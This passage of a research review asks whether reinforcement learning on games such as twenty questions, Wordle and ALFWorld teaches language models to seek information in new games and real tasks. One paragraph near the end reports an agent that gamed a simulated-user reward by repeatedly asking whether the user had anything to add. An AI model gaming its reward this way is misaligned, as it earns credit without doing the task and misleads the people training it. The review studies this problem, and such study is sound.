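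| Test | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions, new secrets | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Guess my city | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Murder mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |

For the larger model, ΔBelief-RL's lead was greater in every new game than in twenty questions, the game it had practised. Training with the better reward therefore taught it more than how to win at twenty questions. However, the reported comparisons on the new games are with other models that had also practised twenty questions, not with the original Qwen3. ΔBelief-RL could therefore also lead at murder mystery if practice with StarPO made a model worse at that game. Some damage of this kind is plausible, because the lead is much larger in murder mystery than in twenty questions. Murder mystery is also a lenient test, since a random accusation among five suspects is right 20% of the time.

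The printed games give a better idea of what carried over. In one game of guess my city, the secret city was Ujjain, in Madhya Pradesh, India. The StarPO player went through India's states one at a time. On its seventh turn it learned that the city was in central India near the Kshipra river, which is enough to identify Ujjain, but it asked about five more states before reaching the right one. It then guessed Varanasi and Ayodhya, both in Uttar Pradesh, a state it had already ruled out. The ΔBelief-RL player also tried some wrong states and cities, but it asked early on about the city's religious importance. When a reply mentioned a particular temple and festival, it named Ujjain on the next turn, its ninth.

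Both players asked only yes-or-no questions in guess my city, although it allows open ones. This habit from twenty questions hurt them here. The StarPO player also played customer service like twenty questions when a car was vibrating because of a worn engine mount. It spent turn after turn trying to identify the make and model, and never found the fault. The ΔBelief-RL player worked through possible causes and found it in ten turns.

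The experimenters also extended twenty questions to 50 turns. The 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL finished 26 points ahead of the StarPO model, so it had not merely learned to play to a 20-turn limit. They also replaced the model that answers the questions. ΔBelief-RL led the supervised model from which it started by 22 points with the answerer used in training, 21 points with DeepSeek-v3.2, and 14 points with the larger Qwen3-235B. Some of the skill may therefore depend on how the training answerer responds. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern for games with opponents, and tests its models against unfamiliar players as well as on unfamiliar games.

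### Games with less in common

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, hangman, Wordle, blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, then tested them on Mastermind and a maze. As in LaMer, the model gets three linked attempts at each task, and the hidden code or map stays the same. The training reward is the number of attempts it wins. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, while the maze shares little with the training games except hidden information, so the study tests transfer to both similar and different structures.

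The trained models improved on both games. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, on average across the two, and clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also found consistent gains with model size, from 4 to 14 billion parameters. They contrast their results with the 2% success rate they give for Paprika on Mastermind.

That contrast overstates their method's advantage, because the two versions of Mastermind differ. Theirs allows nine guesses, three per attempt. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which also tests transfer from Wordle and Minesweeper to Mastermind and a maze, uses the same limits, with codes of three different digits from 1 to 6. If Lin and colleagues used the same codes, their player had only 120 possibilities to search, compared with 10,000 in Paprika's version. Even so, the gain suggests that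 practice at other games can improve a model's play at Mastermind once it can handle the game's feedback.

*Witness* (2026) is a suite of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Some test games combine basic rules from the training games in new ways, while others use basic rules that were absent from training. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on both groups during 30 rounds of reinforcement learning. It started near zero on the games with unfamiliar rules but ended at about the same level on both. This is some evidence that a model can learn how to discover rules. However, all the games have the same controls, so the model may have scored near zero at first because it handled the controls badly, and caught up by learning to use them.

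A model can improve at new games without getting better at seeking information. *Orak* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models of two sizes on ten video games, and they then played significantly better at two others, Super Mario and the number puzzle 2048. Neither game depends much on asking for hidden facts. On new stages or characters in familiar games, both sizes improved in only three of five games. A new scenario in a known game can evidently be harder than a new game, so the three degrees of novelty aren't strictly ordered by difficulty.

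A higher score on a new game does not always mean better exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on bandits, then tested them for six times as many rounds and on other kinds of bandit. The skill carried over, more reliably after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But training also encouraged the models to seek short-term rewards, which can hurt their performance later, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues had found with GPT-4.

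### Practice that makes other games worse

The clearest negative results come from Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used the same base model as Paprika, Llama-3.1-8B, and four text environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They first gave the model some supervised training, because without it the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld. They then trained it on one environment at a time for 150 steps and tested it on all four, averaging over three runs.

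| Practised environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

The model improved greatly at the games it practised but got worse at the others in all twelve combinations, though some of the losses are small enough to be chance. When the starting model had not had the supervised training, success on unpractised games fell in four of six combinations and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other two.

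The model did worse in SciWorld after practicing a similar game than after practicing a very different one. SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve moving and using objects in rooms, but practice at ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%. Practice at Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments do less damage when they show the player more text on each turn and require longer plans. ALFWorld's descriptions average 1,572 characters, about half as many as Sokoban's. The researchers acknowledge that, with only four environments, many other differences could explain why some did more damage than others.

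They therefore tested the amount of text directly, by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes. This usually reduced the performance losses in other environments. After practice at WebShop, for example, success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it. But that was the only one of 15 comparisons in which the model finished above its starting level, so the extra text mostly helped the model keep what it could already do. Step-by-step written reasoning was similarly important for preserving performance in other environments, though it did not always raise scores in the practised one.

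Other researchers have seen narrow training fail in the same way. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* reports that Sarangi and Salam (2026) trained small models to reason about what other people believe and know. The models improved on familiar kinds of problems, but the gains did not carry over when the structure of the task changed.

### Does a greater variety of games help?

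Tajwar and colleagues suggest that training on more game families will keep improving play in unfamiliar games. Their experiments don't test this, because every leave-one-out model trained on nine families. A comparison with Liu and colleagues' results, which used the same base model, appears to support the suggestion. Training on nine families improved play in a tenth, while Liu and colleagues found that training on one environment hurt performance in the other three.

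But the two studies differ in more than the number of families. Paprika changes the model relatively little, by training it on a fixed collection of its own best games. Liu and colleagues used live reinforcement learning and raised success at ALFWorld by 60 points, so their training could do more damage to other skills. They found that larger gains in the practised environment don't fully explain larger losses in the others. When they trained on Sokoban for twice as long, it still ranked first or second for preserving other skills. Their environments also differ more from each other than Paprika's families do. Each has its own commands, whereas Paprika's ten families all use ordinary chat messages and six share an answer format.

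*Stratagem* (2026) compares practice at a single game with practice at several, but it measures the results on nine tests of reasoning, not on new games. Practice at several games gave the best result on six of the nine. The largest reported gain, 6.7 points on a mathematics competition, is equivalent to two of its 30 problems. Practice at a single game did best on tests that required that game's particular skill. The study also reports small leads over an earlier method on three unfamiliar games, including 0.20 in Snake and 0.08 in Truth and Deception, but that comparison varies the training method, not the number of games.

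*GIFT* (2026) criticises studies of this kind for using too few games and rarely analysing training on several at once. A direct test would train separate models on one, three, six and nine families, then try them all on the same family left out of training. Each model would need the same total number of games, so that a benefit from more data isn't mistaken for a benefit from variety. The experimenters would also need to repeat the test with different selections of families, because adding guess my city to a set should help with twenty questions far more than adding Minesweeper does, regardless of any effect of variety.

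The hypothesis is plausible but not yet proven. The results from twenty questions show that the training method also matters, since two models that practised the same single game performed very differently on other games.

### What carries over?

A model's improvement in an unfamiliar game has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model could have learned a strategy that works there too, such as narrowing the possibilities before guessing. It could have become used to the interface, meaning the answer format, turn limit and style of the replies. Or it could have become better at using a long conversation, remembering what it has ruled out and not repeating itself.

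| Explanation | Where it predicts gains | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | Mostly in games of similar structure | Broader questions in guess my city | Little gain on Mastermind after Wordle; ALFWorld practice hurts SciWorld |
| Shared interface | In any game with the same format, whatever strategy it needs | Large gain on the bandit; losses between environments with different commands | Different transfer from two rewards on the same game |
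| Better use of the conversation | In long games, and wherever replies have to be combined | The lead at 50 turns; quicker use of clues in guess my city | No lasting advantage on bandits with many arms |

The interface explanation fits Paprika's bandit result well, since fewer format errors alone could produce a gain of that size. But familiarity with the interface can't easily explain ΔBelief-RL's lead over StarPO, because both models had practised the same game in the same format. The same applies to the lead of Lin and colleagues' method over ordinary reinforcement learning, and in both cases the reward changed what the model learned to do.

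Shared strategy is a better explanation for the question games, where the habits are visible in the transcripts. It also explains the unhelpful habits, such as asking only yes-or-no questions about a city. A model that had learned the general principle of asking the most informative question would have used open questions as soon as the rules allowed them. These models seem to have carried over something closer to a style of questioning.

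Using a conversation well also means working out why something succeeded. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests this in recent models, without training them. An agent plays a game ten times, and either everything stays the same or the visible details change while the underlying rule stays the same. An agent that remembers only which option worked can do well in the first case and still fail in the second. Changing the details slowed learning much more for Claude Sonnet 5 and the Gemini Flash models than for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

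The transfer in Paprika probably has more than one cause. Better formatting and more careful counting could explain much of the gain on the bandit game, while transfer among the question games more likely comes from a shared style of asking. Researchers could test the bandit result by giving the leave-one-out model one bandit with an unfamiliar answer format and another with a running count of each button's payouts. If its advantage over the untrained model disappeared with the new format, better formatting would be the main cause. If it disappeared with the running count, the training had mostly taught the model to keep track of earlier replies. If the advantage remained in both tests, that would be much better evidence that the model had learned how to explore.

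## Does practice on games help with real tasks, and does it cost anything?

Training on games could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions or following instructions. To check, Tajwar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B six standard tests before and after Paprika's training.

### The cost in general ability

| Test | What it measures | Before | After (standard error) |
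|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies over two turns, out of 10 | 7.88 | 8.14 (0.03) |
| AlpacaEval | How often a judge prefers the reply to a reference reply | 33.6% | 33.5% (0.3) |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 33.5% | 32.8% (1.5) |
| Math (Hard) | Hard mathematics problems | 24.6% | 25.3% (0.3) |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 46.7% | 46.2% (0.1) |
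| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 84.4% | 85.4% (0.3) |

The scores after training are averages over three runs. The model lost about half a point on MMLU-Pro in every run but gained a point on IFEval. None of the changes is large, which rules out broad damage to its knowledge, its mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. One kind of over-asking, answering clear requests with questions, is also unlikely, because it should have lowered the model's AlpacaEval and IFEval scores.

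The tests barely measure how well a model handles unclear requests, because they supply what it needs to answer. Even MT-Bench only adds a second request from the user. The tests could also miss damage to other multi-turn skills. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that fine-tuning on one dialogue game can make a model worse at another.

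Paprika was also unlikely to do much damage to the model's general ability, because its small updates on the model's own games change the model relatively little. Tajwar and colleagues tested for such damage because it would hinder scaling up the method with live reinforcement learning, but their results cover only the offline version.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed a model's medical exam scores, which is somewhat reassuring, though the model practised diagnosis instead of games. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 53.5% to 52.5% on English questions and from 82.8% to 82.9% on Chinese ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by supervised fine-tuning changed more, gaining 5.5 points in English and losing 2.6 in Chinese. Because the models differ in size, the comparison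 can't show that reinforcement learning itself changes scores less.

### Claims of general gains

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, argue that the right games could make a model more capable in general. They propose *cross-entropy games*, in which the reward depends on how surprising a judge model finds a piece of text:

$$\text{xent}(x \mid y) = -\log P(x \mid y)$$

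Here $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability the judge assigns to text $x$ given text $y$. In one game, the player sees a passage and writes a short text that makes the passage more probable to the judge. If the rules forbid copying, a good summary should score well. A program can generate many such games because the judge's probabilities provide the score.

To choose the next game, they define the *transfer value* from game $G$ to game $H$ as the model's score on $H$ after practising $G$, minus its score before. The same definition works for an outside test. Paprika's transfer value for hard mathematics, for example, was 0.7 points. They then pick the game with the highest value of

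$$\mathcal{O} = \frac{qd + bp}{l}$$

where $q$ measures how much the new game improves play at earlier games, and $d$ how much of it those games had not already taught. The gain on an outside benchmark is $b$, $p$ sets how much that gain counts, and $l$ is the length of the game's code.

Hongler and colleagues derive this formula from assumptions about the properties a consistent rule must have. They also assume, without proof, that cross-entropy games can teach approximately anything that another series of automatically scored tasks can teach. Their only experiment simulates 256 games and 64 skills and doesn't train a language model. In the simulation, choosing games by the formula beat choosing at random, as long as the setting that favours diversity was high enough.

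In the simulation, practice can only add to a skill, so training on one game never makes the player worse at another, whereas Llama got worse in all twelve combinations that Liu and colleagues tested. The simulation compares ways of choosing games by assuming that practice carries over, so it provides no evidence that practice does. Many cross-entropy games also have no hidden information that the player could ask about, so even a general gain from them might not improve its questions.

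### The nearest test on realistic tasks

Direct tests of whether game practice improves real inquiry are scarce. The closest is *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3 models to imitate conversations by GPT-4o, then used live reinforcement learning in five settings. Two are guessing games, in which the model looks for the hidden explanation of a strange story or a hidden rule for numbers. Two others, travel planning and customer service, resemble real work, and in the fifth the model tries to change someone's mind. A language model played the user throughout.

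The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the way of assigning rewards that worked best on average.

| Test | Part of training? | Test tasks | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Yes | 471 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Customer service with tools | Yes | 165 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Hidden number rule | Yes | 78 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind | No | 41 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
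| Clarifying a vague request | No | 40 | 1.74 | 1.81 |

The model improved greatly on the kinds of task it had practised, but hardly at all on vague requests. With the other three ways of assigning rewards, it scored 1.74, 1.72 and 1.60 on vague requests, where the score adds up points over several turns and so can exceed 1. None of these scores is better than the score without training, and one is clearly worse.

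Even the small gain may not come from the games. Travel planning also requires finding out what someone wants, and GPT-4o, which the model first learned to imitate, scores 1.90 on vague requests. Some of the larger gains may also come from learning the interface, since every message has to go through a standard tool and the untrained Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, scored zero on customer service.

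Qian and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model with people instead of a simulated user, but only in two guessing games. Its score at guessing what the user had in mind was 0.78 with people, up from 0.61 with the simulated user. The people treated it as a cooperative game and volunteered hints, such as roughly how long ago an event had happened. The untrained model didn't play with people, so the result doesn't show that training helped. There were only five participants, and M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that the simplified procedure could have leaked information to the model.

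There seem to be no published tests of how a model that practised only games does at other kinds of real inquiry, such as diagnosing a fault with a real customer, taking a patient's history or finding a software bug. Paprika's customer service family isn't such a test, because GPT-4o-mini plays the customer.

### Training on the task itself

The evidence is stronger for training a model directly on the questions it will need to ask. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) did this for medicine, using the same Llama-3.1-8B model as Paprika. The researchers collected questions people had asked patients on an online health forum, then had a larger model rewrite each one to be better or worse in one respect at a time. Three of the six respects apply to any question (whether it is clear, focused and answerable). The others are whether it is medically accurate, relevant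 to the diagnosis and free of wording that favours one diagnosis.

They used preference pairs to train a separate copy of the model for each aspect, then averaged the copies' weights. In the test, the combined model questioned a simulated patient, and a separate program used the replies to answer one of 302 multiple-choice medical questions. Every comparison used the same program, so differences in the results come from the questions put to the patient.

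Accuracy rose from 72.5% with the untrained model to 88.1%, which cut errors by more than half. Most of this gain came from imitating the forum's questions, which alone raised accuracy to 85.1%. The remaining gain is only nine test questions. The answering program scored 86.8% when it had all the patient's information, so the trained model had little room to improve. Li and colleagues take the higher 88.1% as a sign that the model's questions also guide the program's reasoning, but the difference is only four test questions.

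A further experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model compared training on general and medical qualities. Accuracy started at 73.5%. Training on the three general qualities (being clear, focused and answerable) raised it to 81.8%, training on the three medical ones raised it to 86.1%, and training on all six raised it to 87.8%. The general qualities alone therefore produced more than half of the full gain. Games could help teach these qualities, but the model learned them from medical questions, and a game of twenty questions might not teach them as well.

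M R and colleagues provide the best evidence from tests with real people. They trained Qwen3-8B to clarify requests for images. They removed some of the details from a full description of an image and turned the rest into a short request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

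A similar approach has worked for software requests. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. But it asked them all in a single turn, so the result doesn't show whether the model can follow up on a reply.

None of these studies includes a model trained on games, so they can't show how much more domain training helps than game training. An easy first test would be to run Paprika's released model in Li and colleagues' simulator in place of theirs. Both started from the same model, so a score near 72.5% would suggest that training on games does little to help with a doctor's task, while a score near 88.1% would suggest that training on medical questions is unnecessary.

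A fair comparison would also need equal budgets that cover preparation as well as training. Paprika's model played about 250,000 games to produce its data, while Li and colleagues used a very large model to rewrite questions and needed medical knowledge to decide what makes a good one. The test should include several fields, because a game suite only has to be built once, while domain training has to be repeated for each new field. It should also include a model that practises games first and then trains on a small amount of domain data, since games might reduce the amount needed even if they can't replace it.

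Finally, the test needs real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides a design in which people and simulated users bring the same 165 customer service problems to an agent. The difference between the two groups shows how far a score from simulated users can be trusted.

### How real inquiry differs from a game

Several features that make games convenient for training are missing from real conversations.

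| In most of the games | In real inquiry | Possible fault after game training |
|---|---|---|
| There is one hidden answer | There may be several causes, or the user may not have decided | Looking for a single answer that doesn't exist |
| The respondent knows the truth and tries to report it | The user may be vague or mistaken | Ruling out the right answer after one wrong reply |
| The turn limit is known | The user may leave at any time | Saving the most useful questions for too late |
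| The environment announces success | Often nobody confirms the answer | Not knowing when to stop |
| Every question costs one turn | Some questions take much more effort to answer | Asking for things the user can't easily find out |

Users' impatience alone can change which strategy is best. If a user has a 10% chance of giving up after each question, a model that always finds the fault after ten questions will succeed only 35% of the time. A model that stops after five questions, with a 70% chance of being right, will succeed 41% of the time. In a game whose only limit is 20 turns, the ten-question model would win every time and the five-question model 70% of the time.

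M R and colleagues built this problem into their training. Their simulated users varied in patience, which the model couldn't see. The number of missing details also varied, so the model couldn't learn to ask a fixed number of questions. After each reply, it had to decide whether to ask another question. When the questions ended, it had to work with what it had learned.

Questions in real tasks also differ in how much their answers matter. M R and colleagues define the value of a question $a$, given the conversation so far $h$, as

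$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where $o$ is the user's reply, $y$ is the result the assistant produces and $U(y)$ is what that result is worth to the user. The value is the average improvement in the best available result from hearing the reply.

In twenty questions, only the secret matters, so a model never has to learn that two equally informative questions can differ in value to the user. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. The table could be oak or pine and the food could be pancakes or cereal, with even odds for each, so asking about either provides 1 bit of information. But suppose the right wood is worth 0.4 to the user and the right food only 0.02. Since a guess would be right half the time, asking about the wood has a value of 0.2 and asking about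 the food 0.01.

A question can also be informative but impossible to answer. In *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies the same method to twenty questions, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, a model prompted to split the candidates evenly sometimes asked about the items' names instead of their properties. Asking whether a fault's name starts with a letter from A to M may halve the list, but a customer who doesn't know what is wrong can't answer. *Asking What Matters* therefore rewards questions that users can realistically answer as well as those relevant to the task.

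Over-asking has appeared in training with simulated users, though not in training on games. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. The cooperative simulated user revealed another part of its goal each time, so this strategy earned high rewards for information, but it failed on harder problems that required precise questions. The experimenters then made the simulated user stricter during training.

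Paprika is more likely to make a model guess prematurely because it favours the fastest wins. However, nobody seems to have measured how often a game-trained model gives a real user a wrong answer too early.
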